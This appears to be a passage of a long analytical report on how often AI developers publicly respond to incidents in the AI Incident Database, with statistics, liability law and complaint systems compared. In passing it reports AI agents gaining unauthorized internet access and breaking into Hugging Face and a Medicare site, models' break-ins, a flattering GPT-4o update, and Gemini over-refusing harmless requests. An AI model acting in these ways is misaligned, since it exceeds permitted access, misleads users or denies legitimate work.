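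Only five reports were official, proactive responses, and the paper describes three of them. Microsoft published a blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist and antisemitic messages within a day of its launch. Knightscope issued its report on the shopping-centre collision. Google acknowledged on X that its Gemini chatbot was producing inaccurate historical images, such as racially diverse Nazis. The paper's appendix mentions two more statements, which may be the other two responses. A start-up tweeted ideas for new safeguards after people misused cloned celebrity voices, and Microsoft's Bing team blogged about changes to its chatbot.

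The AIID had hoped that developers and deployers would submit responses directly to the database, but none of the responses appeared to have come from them this way. If only direct submissions counted, the response rate would be about zero.

The paper is inconsistent about the number of tagged reports. Its results section refers to "5 out of the 64 reports", but elsewhere the total is 163. The larger total is the better one to quote because it fits the finding that 97% of reports failed the definition, whereas five out of 64 would leave 92%.

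The strict rate is at most 5 ÷ 962, or about 0.5% of incidents. It would be lower if two of the five statements concerned the same incident. This limit applies only to responses that editors tagged. The researchers closely read only the 48 tagged incidents, so they could have missed an official statement about one of the other 914.

The 0.5% also depends on the researchers' strict reading of the AIID's definition of a response. They counted only a "proactive and direct acknowledgement" of the incident, but the definition requires only a public official response from an entity allegedly responsible. A spokesperson's statement is official and becomes public when a newspaper prints it, so on this reading the publisher of *Sports Illustrated* did respond, even if its answer was unsatisfactory.

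There are so few cases that if another researcher accepted five more incidents as having an official response, the strict rate would double to 1%. The paper doesn't report how often two people agreed when classifying responses. A repeat of the study would be more useful if two people classified each response separately and published how often they agreed.

### Which incidents belong in the denominator

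It makes little sense to ask how often companies respond and then include incidents in which nobody knows which company was involved. In the Cambridge data, neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, or about 90. The same was true of 29% of the incidents with a tagged response, or about 14. Removing both groups gives:

(48 − 14) ÷ (962 − 90) = 34 ÷ 872 = 3.9%

Removing the 14 incidents that no company could answer lowers the response rate from 5.0% to 3.9%, because those incidents had tags only for the reactions of other people, such as the Westfield parents. Removing unanswerable incidents would normally raise the rate.

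The 3.9% is also the highest response rate for responsible parties that these tags could support, even if indirect acknowledgements count. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the remaining 34 incidents may be tagged only for outsiders' reactions. The rate therefore falls between 0.5% and 3.9%, depending on whether indirect acknowledgements count.

Researchers also disagree about when a developer is "known". According to an undated page from the MIT AI Risk Repository, the developer is unknown in almost half of reported incidents. In the Cambridge data, that share can't be more than 28.5%, because both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5% of incidents. The two projects used different copies of the data, and they may also have treated general labels differently. To calculate a response rate for developers alone, a researcher would divide by at least 688 of the 962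 incidents using the Cambridge figures, but by only about 500 using the MIT share.

The AIID's move away from the label "unknown" makes this problem harder to spot. A researcher who filters out only that word would keep incidents whose listed deployer is "scammers", who can't be expected to respond publicly. In the Cambridge study, the incidents without a known party included 44 actual or attempted scams. The denominator should include an incident only if the record names a person or organisation that could respond.

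One incident can also involve several organisations. If a lawyer files false citations that ChatGPT invented, the lawyer is the deployer and OpenAI is the developer. If only the lawyer apologises, the incident has a response, but not from OpenAI. To compare companies, it is better to count each pairing of an incident and an organisation. This case would have two pairings and one response, and only OpenAI's pairing, which has no response, would count towards OpenAI's rate.

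One response can also cover several incidents. After three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, Detroit's police changed how they used facial recognition, and editors attached the resulting response to two incidents. Both incidents should count as answered, but they are not independent evidence of the police's willingness to respond.

### How long a company has to answer

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a response may come months or years after the incident. Response rates will therefore tend to look lower for recent incidents than for old ones.

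Suppose companies eventually respond to 8% of incidents, with half of the responses coming within 90 days and the other half in the second year after the incident. A researcher who counted responses in March 2027 would find a rate of 8% for incidents from 2024 but little more than 4% for those from 2026. Companies would appear to have become about half as responsive, although their behaviour had not changed.

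The Cambridge study set no time limit and counted any tag that was in the database on 10 March 2025. By then, there had been more than eight years to tag Knightscope's collision, but only a few weeks to tag an incident from February 2025.

To allow the same response time for every incident, a researcher could count only responses made within a fixed period, such as 90 days, and leave out any incident more recent than that. A longer period would catch more responses but delay the results.

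The researcher also has to decide when the period starts. Starting on the date of the event would be unfair in cases that stay secret. OpenAI's agent gained access to the Australian Medicare website on 18 June 2026, so a 90-day period starting that day would have ended on 16 September, eight days before the public learned of the event. OpenAI had emailed Services Australia by then, but the email was private and so doesn't count as a public response.

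It is usually better to start counting from the first public report. The AIID stores a publication date for each report, so the earliest date can serve as an approximation, although editors may not have attached the first article published. Statements made before that date should also count. Sullivan & Cromwell wrote its letter three days before the press covered the case, and excluding the letter would mean wrongly recording the firm as silent.

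### Who built the system and who was harmed

Richards and colleagues also asked whether some kinds of incident were more likely to get a response. They found that the same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. They concluded that having a known responsible party does not make a response more likely, and may make it less likely.

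Their percentages can be turned back into approximate counts:

| Developer and deployer | All incidents | With a tagged response | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same organisation | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |
| Different, or only one of them known | 439 | 18 | 4.1% |
| Neither known | 90 | 14 | 15.6% |

Incidents with no known party have a much higher rate, but none of those tags can refer to a statement by a known developer or deployer. They show that parents, police and legislators react strongly when there is nobody to hold responsible. Among incidents with at least one known party, the rates are 3.7% and 4.1%, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The data therefore support the weaker conclusion that identifying the responsible company is not enough to produce a response, but they don't show that it makes a response less likely.

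The study's comparisons by type of victim are based on even fewer cases. Only seven of the incidents with responses involved an organisation harming users with a system it had both developed and deployed. In three of these, the authorities held the organisation to account, sometimes under existing trading or data laws. The responses to the other four were mostly minor, such as a brief acknowledgement or the temporary removal of a feature.

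Richards and colleagues contrast these cases with one in which the victim was an organisation. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay harmed users, but opened an official investigation within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation. Richards and colleagues call the evidence that organisations get more substantial responses tentative. The two incidents differed in many other ways, so the contrast is a reason to collect more cases but doesn't establish how Microsoft treats different victims.

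Responses were also scarce when governments used AI. In roughly 94 incidents, or 37% of those where the developer and deployer were known and different, a public body deployed another organisation's system and harmed members of the public. The researchers found only one response in this group, the one about facial recognition in Detroit.

The researchers found several responses from large technology companies to incidents involving language models they ran themselves, such as Tay and Gemini, but none when another business or individual had deployed the company's model. They suggest that supplying models through other businesses may have reduced the pressure on developers to respond. But they don't give the number of incidents in each group, so readers can't calculate the two response rates. If companies respond to only a few per cent of incidents, a small group of incidents could easily have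 no responses by chance.

### How the definition has changed

In version 2 of the AIID's guide, dated October 2026, Atherton and McGregor instead define a response as a concrete action that someone takes in reaction to an incident, such as suspending the system, correcting an error, paying compensation, suing or opening an investigation. A developer or deployer can take the action, but so can a regulator, court, legislature, insurer or harmed party. A general policy announcement doesn't count unless it is tied to the incident or to a clearly defined group of incidents.

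The new definition is much broader than the original in who may respond, but narrower in that it requires an action instead of a statement.

| What happens after the incident | Original definition | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer apologises and explains the failure | Response | Response (the guide lists an apology as redress) |
| The developer suspends the product without public comment | Not a response | Response |
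| A spokesperson denies that the company was at fault | Arguable | Probably not a response |
| A court fines the deployer, which says nothing | Not a response | Response |
| Police investigate an anonymous deepfake | Not a response | Response |

The change brings the rule closer to what editors were already doing. Many of the tags that failed the original definition in the Cambridge study would pass the new one, including those for the police investigation in Westfield, so the 97% failure rate applies only to the original definition. A newspaper's opinion piece about the case would still fail because it is not a concrete action.

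A chart that spans both definitions could show a large rise in responses without any change in companies' behaviour. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents a year. Developers or deployers apologise publicly for 40, and regulators, courts or the police act on another 100. The response rate would be 4% under the original definition and 14% under version 2. Someone who read 14% as a rate for companies would think companies had become more than three times as responsive.

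The safest way to follow a trend is to reclassify the responses from both periods under one definition. This is easy if the people compiling the data record who made each response, what kind of action or statement it was, when it happened and where the evidence is. Anyone can then calculate a response rate for developers alone, for all companies or for everyone.

The AIID's index of entities also lists responses beside incident counts. Regulators and courts can now respond too, so a researcher should check that a response listed for a company's incident came from the company.

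The most recent published count of the AIID's responses seems to be the Cambridge study's, which used a copy of the database from March 2025. By September 2026, the database's incident numbers had reached 1697. If editors had tagged no responses to the newer incidents, the overall rate would have fallen from 5.0% to about 2.8%. If they had applied the broader definition generously, the rate could be much higher. The 5.0% is therefore best quoted as the rate in March 2025.

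### Why rates for single companies are unstable

Most companies have too few recorded incidents for a meaningful response rate. A company that has responded to one of its ten incidents has a response rate of 10%, but one more response would double it.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain such a rate is. The Wilson interval is suitable for small samples and low percentages. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of incidents and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

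[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For one response in ten incidents, this gives a range from about 2% to 40%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give −9% to 29%, but a response rate can't be negative.

| Responses | Incidents | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
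| 3 | 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 6% to 17% |
| 48 | 962 | 5.0% | 3.8% to 6.6% |

If one company responds to three of ten incidents and another responds to one of ten, the first has three times the response rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance because the intervals for the two rates overlap for most of their length. Even a company that responded to none of its ten incidents might have a long-run response rate of a quarter.

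A researcher would need about 200 incidents from each of two companies to reliably tell a 10% response rate from a 20% one. Few companies have that many. Apart from Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft, the listed companies in Chincholikar and Chawla's study had only about four incidents each. A company with four incidents can only have a response rate of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

The Wilson interval also assumes that a company's response to each incident is independent of its responses to the others. If a carmaker has ten similar crashes on record and addresses them all in one statement, that single decision raises its response rate from 0% to 100%, so the real uncertainty is much greater than the interval shows.

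The interval also doesn't account for incidents that never reached the database, responses that editors missed, or disagreements about what counts. The last row of the table has a narrow range, 3.8% to 6.6%, because its sample of 962 is large. Applying the original definition strictly to the same tags gives 0.5%, which is outside that range.

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty in a response rate by grouping companies, such as all chatbot developers, or by combining several years of data. For a single company with only a few incidents, a list of those incidents and the company's responses is more informative than a percentage.

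## What a low response rate signals

In the AIID, at most a few per cent of incidents have a public statement from a company responsible for the system. Such a low rate could mean that AI companies care little about the harm their systems do, but there are at least five other explanations.

| Why a company has not responded | What this explanation predicts | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
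| Nobody asked it | It answers once someone asks | A dated request, and what followed |
| It answered elsewhere | A statement exists outside the database | A search of its website, social media, court filings and the press |
| Nobody could identify it, or it disputes its role | Silence is most common where the link to the company is weakest | Product logs, contracts or a denial |
| Its lawyers advised silence | It answers harmless incidents but not those that could lead to a lawsuit | The dates of legal claims and of its statements |
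| It fixed the fault quietly | The failure stops | Repeated tests and release notes |
| It did not care | The failure continues after the company learns of it | Ignored requests and repeat incidents |

The AI Incident Database invites any organisation that appears in an incident to submit a response, but its page on responses doesn't mention editors contacting each one. A small supplier may not know that it is in the database. The editors could measure the effect of contacting companies by picking half of the unanswered incidents at random, sending the companies involved the record and a deadline, and comparing their response rate with that of the rest.

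A researcher could check for missed responses by taking 100 random incidents with no tagged response and searching for official statements. The news articles already attached to each incident are a good place to start, because they often quote a spokesperson.

Disputes over a company's role are harder to settle. Several families sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, over harm to their children. They also sued Google because of its ties to the start-up, including its hiring of the co-founders, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). If a database listed both companies, Google might think that only Character.AI could explain how the chatbot worked. But if Google denied having a role, an editor could still use that reply to correct the record or mark the role as disputed.

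When Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, Character.AI declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond to a reporter. Because they had been asked, legal advice is a more likely explanation than a lack of inquiries. One case can't confirm this, but a pattern in a company's responses could. If a company usually explains its chatbot's embarrassing mistakes but stops commenting as soon as someone files a claim, its lawyers are probably the reason.

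A tester can check for an unannounced fix by giving the system the input that caused the failure again. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester would need to repeat the test many times, preferably on both the old and new versions. Even if the failure no longer occurs, a general upgrade may have removed the fault without anyone at the company having read about the incident.

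Indifference is the hardest explanation to establish because the others would produce the same silence. The best evidence would be that a company knew about the fault, faced no lawsuit, ignored repeated requests and let the same failure happen again. More than one explanation can also apply, for instance if engineers fix a fault while lawyers advise against announcing it.

### The liability argument

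*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the legal explanation. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build their own incident collections and share them with the AIID. Eight years after he began the work, this has mostly not happened, and he blames liability law.

Companies know more than outsiders about how their systems fail, but they also have more reason not to write those failures down. An incident record documents harm, which a person must prove to win damages under tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Product liability extends tort law by making companies liable for defective products, and US courts have begun to apply it to digital products. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A detailed and honest account of a failure would help engineers prevent a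 repeat, but it would also help the lawyers of anyone who sued.

Many companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, so he doesn't claim that companies ignore their failures. These records serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without describing anything as harm. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. He is working on a design for this with the organisation Arcadia Impact.

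His proposal could make products safer without raising the response rate. A company that followed it perfectly might learn from every incident and publish nothing. Outsiders couldn't tell it apart from a company that had learned nothing, at least until someone tested the product.

He thinks governments face the same problem. Collecting data on computer security is politically easy because most people accept that it serves both companies and the public, but collecting data that could increase powerful companies' liabilities is much harder. He therefore recommends that governments start with AI security incidents and expand later.

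### What the court cases establish

McGregor's main example is a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction. In March 2026 a jury found, though not unanimously, that Meta and Google's YouTube had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and had failed to warn users adequately, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman who began using YouTube at six, won $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

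The verdict is not yet final. In early June, the judge rejected both companies' requests for a new trial. Meta appealed in July, after McGregor published his argument, and Google said it would also appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

McGregor writes that roughly 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting for the verdict as a precedent. That number may be too low, since Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* counts more than 3,300 cases in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court. "Precedent" is too strong a word, because a jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts. The verdict may still affect what the parties in those cases will accept in a settlement, and a ruling on appeal could carry more legal weight.

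The trial does support his point about discovery. The plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other executives described efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). But these documents were about business strategy, so the jury would have seen them even if Meta had kept no record of harmful incidents. The jury also faulted the companies for not warning users about risks they knew of, so a record showing that a company promptly warned people about a problem it found might help its defence.

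His second example is the Character.AI settlement. The best-known of these cases concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide. The families' claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death, but the court filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed the Setzer case after the agreement and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. A settlement decides no legal question, so this one shows only that the companies preferred settling to going to trial.

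McGregor also mentions the growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI. *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker from the same month, lists new suits over a teenager's fatal overdose and by the state of Florida. The claims in these suits were still allegations.

The cases show that AI companies have good reason to worry about lawsuits. But most incidents recorded in the AIID never reach a court, so the cases can't tell us how often companies don't respond because of this worry.

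### Companies that publish anyway

Liability is not the deciding factor in whether companies disclose incidents, since some have published information that a plaintiff could use. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, two of which the victims had not noticed. OpenAI began its voluntary reports in September 2026, when the overdose and Florida lawsuits were already under way.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly disclosed security breaches and misbehaviour by models, rather than injuries to users. This fits McGregor's view that security incidents are easier to share because the security industry has decades of experience with disclosure. But two companies are a small sample, and they may have had other motives. Anthropic's review followed OpenAI's disclosure, and a company that expects an incident to become public may prefer to disclose it first.

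The few official responses in the AIID are also vaguer than an engineer would want. Richards and colleagues found that the companies could hardly deny what had happened, and that they promised to improve without explaining what they had learned or would do differently. Google's post about its Gemini chatbot's inaccurate historical images contained no apology as such. It said that showing a wide range of people was generally a good thing but had missed the mark in this case. Microsoft's post on its chatbot Tay described Twitter as the logical place to test it with a "massive group of users". Richards and colleagues object that this presented a contentious decision as an obvious next step.

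Fear of lawsuits may therefore affect what companies say more than whether they speak. Meta and Google both commented on the Los Angeles verdict while planning to appeal. In July, Meta's spokesperson repeated the company's March statement that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". A short denial like this gives opposing lawyers little they can use, but a technical explanation of the cause could help them. A response rate that counts both as responses will miss much of the effect that McGregor describes.

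Careful companies also have a reason to publish safety figures. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without good government safety statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible one. A responsible company would benefit from figures that set it apart, but only if its rivals had to report too. If it alone published, it might look the most dangerous.

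A researcher could test the liability explanation by following the same companies over time. If it is right, the companies should respond less often and say less about causes once someone files a claim. They should also be more open about incidents in which nobody was hurt.

### How much one silence shows

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there are only two kinds of developer, careful and careless, and that careful developers publicly answer 10% of their recorded incidents while careless ones answer 4%. Careful developers are then silent 90% of the time and careless ones 96% of the time. The weight of one silence as evidence of carelessness is the ratio of these two figures:

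0.96 ÷ 0.90 = 1.07

A ratio of 1 would mean that silence carried no information, so 1.07 is very weak evidence. Now suppose that somebody puts every incident directly to the company, and that careful developers answer 80% of the time and careless ones 30%. The ratio becomes:

0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5

How likely it is that a silent company is careless also depends on how common careless companies are to begin with.

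| | Nobody asks directly | Somebody asks every company |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies that stay silent | 90% | 20% |
| Careless companies that stay silent | 96% | 70% |
| Weight of one silence | 1.07 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Chance that a silent company is careless, if half of companies are | 52% | 78% |
| The same chance, if one in five companies is careless | 21% | 47% |

A company that doesn't answer a direct request may still be careful. If only one company in five is careless, a silent company is slightly more likely to be careful than careless.

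The same companies could produce both sets of response rates. If someone asked only one company in eight, and companies never responded unless asked, careful developers would respond to 10% of all incidents (80% ÷ 8) and careless ones to 3.75% (30% ÷ 8). Silence would be weak evidence of carelessness because no one had asked most of the silent companies.

Repeated silences add up slowly as evidence when nobody has asked the developer to respond. Ten in a row have a combined weight of 1.07^10, or about 1.9 to 1. About 20 would match a single silence after a direct request. If a company's lawyers have told it never to comment on incidents, 20 silences are no more informative than one.

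Lawsuits can make a developer's silence uninformative even after a direct request. Suppose that once a family sues, careful developers answer only 20% of requests and careless ones 15%. One silence then has a weight of 0.85 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.06, slightly less than the weight of a silence when nobody asked.

The comparison doesn't depend on the exact percentages, which are unknown. When nearly all companies are silent, one company's silence is very weak evidence about that company. A reporter or buyer who wants to judge a particular developer should send it the allegation, set a deadline, check for pending lawsuits and test whether the fault remains.

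### Systems that ask every company

Two complaint systems outside AI send allegations to companies and publish whether the companies reply. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal regulator, does this for complaints about banks, lenders and credit-reporting agencies. The Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit formerly called the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, does it for allegations of human rights abuse.

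| System | How the company hears of the allegation | What counts as a reply | Latest response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB | The regulator forwards the complaint, usually within a day | Relief, an explanation or an administrative reason for not acting | 99.6% on time (2025) |
| Business and Human Rights Centre | Staff contact the company | Any response to the allegation | 43% on average |
| AIID | A general invitation on its website | A public official statement (original definition) | At most 3.9% (March 2025) |

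The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and forwarded almost 6 million to companies (*Consumer Response Annual Report*, 2026). A company has 15 days to reply, or 60 if it sends an interim explanation first. It answers both the consumer and the bureau. It also chooses the category for its own reply (CFPB, 2025).

The overall rate is so high partly because credit-reporting agencies received 89% of the forwarded complaints and answered 99.9% of them on time. For all other products together, the rate works out to roughly 97%. Among student-loan companies, 31% of replies were late or missing. An earlier CFPB report on private student loans found a late share of about 20%, double that of the year before, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB private education loan ombudsman receives record number of complaints* (2026).

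The rate also includes about 540,800 administrative replies, in which the company gave a reason for not acting on the complaint. In nearly 470,000 of these, the company said it suspected the consumer of fraud, and a single credit-reporting agency made over 90% of those claims. Such complaints count as answered but don't appear in the CFPB's public database, so a response rate calculated from the public data would leave them out. Many of the fraud claims may be correct, since the CFPB is also concerned that credit-repair firms misuse the system.

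Companies returned only about 4,000 complaints, or one in 1,500, because of a current or past lawsuit. This suggests that lawsuits keep few companies from answering routine complaints when a regulator asks. It doesn't refute McGregor, since most complaints about a credit report involve much less money than a wrongful-death claim.

The Business and Human Rights Centre cannot compel companies to reply. Since 2005 it has asked them to respond to allegations from civil-society groups when it can't find an existing response, and it publishes the allegation and the answer together. Its *Company Response Mechanism* reports an average response rate of 43%. The centre invites companies to point out any statement it has missed.

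For a 2025 study of mining, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre did not seek responses from companies that had already made a public statement, faced legal or regulatory action over the abuse, or had no contact details online, according to its *Accelerated demand*. These exclusions rule out three of the innocent explanations for silence. They also remove companies that spoke up without being asked, so the 43% response rate probably understates how often accused companies comment publicly.

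Not every company receives a request in every exercise. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Company disclosure in response to BHRC's migrant worker global analysis of abuse* reports that, before publishing its 2026 analysis, the centre sent requests only to companies linked to at least five cases, out of almost 600 companies in the data.

The response rate used to be higher. Kamminga's *Company Responses to Human Rights Reports* counted 1,317 responses to 1,877 requests between 2005 and January 2014, or 70%. Kamminga, a former trustee of the centre, expected publishing each company's rate to put more pressure on companies to respond. The average has since fallen, but the centre has also expanded into more countries and may now be asking companies that are less used to such requests. In Kamminga's data, Swedish and South African companies answered 93% of requests, while Chinese and Russian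 companies answered about 40%.

Staff followed up with messages and phone calls to several levels of a company, so Kamminga argues that silence must be deliberate. The follow-up rules out an oversight in most cases, but a company can also choose to stay silent because its lawyers advised it to. A silent company may also respond later. China National Petroleum Company ignored six reports about its gas and pipeline projects in Myanmar, then sent a detailed response to the seventh.

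### Whether a reply leads to a remedy

The CFPB's figures allow a rough test because companies must say whether they gave the consumer any relief. Relief can be money or something else, such as a corrected credit report or an end to unwanted calls.

| Product | Late or missing reply | Relief of any kind | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reporting | 0.1% | 40% | 51% |
| Credit card | Under 1% | 31% | 63% |
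| Money transfer and virtual currency | 1% | 4% | 94% |
| Prepaid card | 5% | 21% | 71% |
| Student loan | 31% | 1–2% | 66% |

Faster replies did not always come with more relief. Student-loan companies were the slowest to reply and gave the least relief, but money-transfer companies nearly always replied on time and gave relief in only 4% of cases. Prepaid-card companies were late five times as often as money-transfer companies and gave relief in 21%. Across all products, 53% of complaints ended with only an explanation, and fewer than 1% led to a payment.

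These comparisons are limited because some complaints deserve no relief and the mix of complaints differs between products. The CFPB also found that companies' most common error in categorizing their responses was to choose "explanation" when the consumer had received relief. Even so, companies can clearly reply promptly while providing very little relief. WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports a similar concern from consumer advocates and former CFPB staff, who see signs that consumers may be unhappy with the results even though replies remain timely.

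The evidence on human rights allegations is thinner. The Business and Human Rights Centre says its response rates do not reflect a company's conduct, though it considers them an important sign of openness. Kamminga did not test whether responses led to better conduct or compensation, and he warned that publishing response rates could lead public relations departments to issue more empty statements. Shell had the most allegations in his data, 34, and a response rate of 91%. Companies that had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary code of conduct, answered 88% of requests, compared with about 66% for the rest, but they may simply have had better-organised public relations.

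Kamminga does describe one case in which responses may have mattered. In 2012 the centre asked 11 companies about the US Chamber of Commerce's lobbying against a rule on minerals from conflict zones. Seven responded, and Microsoft, General Electric and Motorola Solutions distanced themselves from the Chamber's position. The SEC adopted the rule soon afterwards. Kamminga credits the responses with making this possible, although the timing alone can't prove it.

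His data are more useful for interpreting the AIID's low rate. Information technology companies answered 68% of the centre's requests, close to the average for all industries. Microsoft answered 75% of its 12 requests and Apple 33%. The allegations mostly concerned factory conditions and internet censorship rather than AI, and the centre accepted a wider range of responses than the AIID's original definition. But technology companies were evidently willing to answer serious accusations when someone asked repeatedly and published the result. The AIID's low rate probably stems at least partly from how the database seeks responses, so it isn't a direct measure of how much AI companies care.

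The AIID could test this by emailing the companies in each new record. It was adding only about 50 records a month in mid-2026, so even a small staff could probably manage that. The database could then label each company "responded", "asked on this date, no response" or "not asked". Lawyers might still prevent some companies from explaining what went wrong, but readers would know which companies the AIID had asked.

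## Answering a reported failure

A developer that learns of a possible failure has to find out whether it happened, stop any continuing harm, repair the system and tell people what happened. Computer security already has a routine for this. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring and Householder, 2021) divides it into discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response, and considers how each would change for machine learning.

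In Incident 1695, an AI scribe reportedly wrote that an Australian patient used psychedelic mushrooms. Suppose the patient complains to the firm that supplies the scribe.

### From complaint to tested fix

The complaint first has to reach someone who can act on it. The firm should reply with the name of a contact and a date for its next update. It should also save the recording, the finished note and the software's version number before routine deletion removes them. The patient can check when the firm replied but not whether anyone has started work.

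Warnings can also get lost inside a company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that agents had internet access they should not have had, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what the team had seen.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must also watch news reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents involving their models, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. A new AIID record can therefore start the process even if nobody contacts the developer.

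Next, the firm tries to reproduce the fault, which can take many attempts with a language model. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a reporting system for AI flaws, points out that models have no clear division between exploited and non-exploited states.

If the scribe invents a detail in 1% of consultations like this one, the chance of seeing no error in *n* attempts is 0.99^*n*. The firm would have an 82% chance of missing the fault in 20 attempts, and would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A statement that the firm "could not reproduce" the fault therefore means little without the number of attempts. An outsider can repeat the test only with access to the same version of the software.

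If the scribe may still be adding false statements to medical records, the firm should contain the fault before trying to reproduce it. It could switch off the feature or go back to an earlier version. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it can quickly roll back a model worldwide and did so after an update made GPT-4o overly flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it could do this within 12 hours. Outsiders can test whether a public feature is off, but they have to rely on the company's account of what is running on its internal systems. A rollback doesn't correct existing errors, so somebody would still have to fix the patient's record.

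The right repair depends on the cause. If the scribe transcribed a word incorrectly, the firm needs better speech recognition. If the language model invented the detail, the firm might add a check that the recording supports every statement in the note. An outsider can rarely confirm the cause without the firm's logs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants independent investigators to examine whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes, according to The Decoder. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

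The firm should tell the patient and the medical practice as soon as it knows the record may be wrong, even if it doesn't yet know why. It should also warn other practices that used the same version, because their patients may not have seen their notes. The people who receive a warning can confirm its date and content, as the Australian government's emails did in the Medicare case.

Next, the developer should publish an account covering the four elements in the AI Incident Database's original definition of a response: what happened, why it happened, what the remedy is and how to prevent a recurrence. Outsiders can compare this account with public records and with statements from the victims and other companies.

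Finally, the firm has to check that the repair works. If the repaired scribe runs *n* times without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, it might still invent a detail in 1% of consultations. Clean runs are also weak evidence if the fault was originally rare. With an original error rate of 0.5%, an unrepaired scribe would still complete 300 clean runs 22% of the time. If the firm publishes its test and the number of runs, outsiders can repeat the check after later updates, since an update may bring the fault back.

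### Four responses compared

The table applies the AIID's four elements to three well-known company statements and to the reports on the Hugging Face incident.

| | Microsoft on Tay | Knightscope on its robot | Google on Gemini's images | OpenAI, METR and Redwood on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 25 March 2016, two days after launch | 13 July 2016, six days after the collision | 23 February 2024, three weeks after launch | 26 August 2026, over six weeks after the break-in |
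| What happened | In outline | Yes, but the family disputed it | Yes, briefly | Yes, with a dated timeline |
| Why | An unspecified vulnerability | No clear explanation | Two faults in how Google tuned the feature | Detailed, but without the prompt |
| Remedy | Apology; Tay taken offline | Apology; invitation to the family | Apology; images of people paused | Model locked away; affected companies notified |
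| Prevention | General promise to anticipate abuse | "Continuous improvement" | Promise of extensive testing | Specific rules on isolation, monitoring and stopping |

On Thursday a Microsoft spokesperson blamed Tay's behaviour on a coordinated effort by some users, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The next day, Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and took responsibility for failing to foresee the attack. But it did not describe the vulnerability the users had exploited, so developers of other chatbots could not test for it.

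Microsoft accidentally released Tay on Twitter again during testing on 30 March, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay posted about drugs, and Microsoft took it offline again. The second failure may have had a different technical cause, but the containment still failed less than a week after the apology.

Knightscope (2016) gave the most precise description of an event, including the robot's number and the time of the collision. It said the robot veered to avoid a child, the child ran backwards into it, and the robot stopped. According to The Robot Report, his mother told a local television station that the robot hit his head and kept moving after he fell. The parents also said a security guard had told them the robot had hurt another child days earlier, but Knightscope claimed a record of 25,000 miles without a reported incident.

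Knightscope said the robot's sensors registered no vibration alert and its motors did not react as they would to an obstacle. This could mean the contact was light, or that the robot missed a collision it should have detected. Sensor logs or security video might have shown which, but the company's statement included neither. Its four-part answer was therefore incomplete on the cause as well as on prevention. The AIID's editors noted only the gap on prevention.

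Google's statement gave a more useful explanation of the cause. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Users could check both claims by asking Gemini for pictures until Google paused the feature. Google also apologized, which it had not done in its earlier post on X. This was Google's third statement that week, according to 9to5Google, so a researcher who saved only the first would have judged the company's response too harshly.

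### The Hugging Face disclosures

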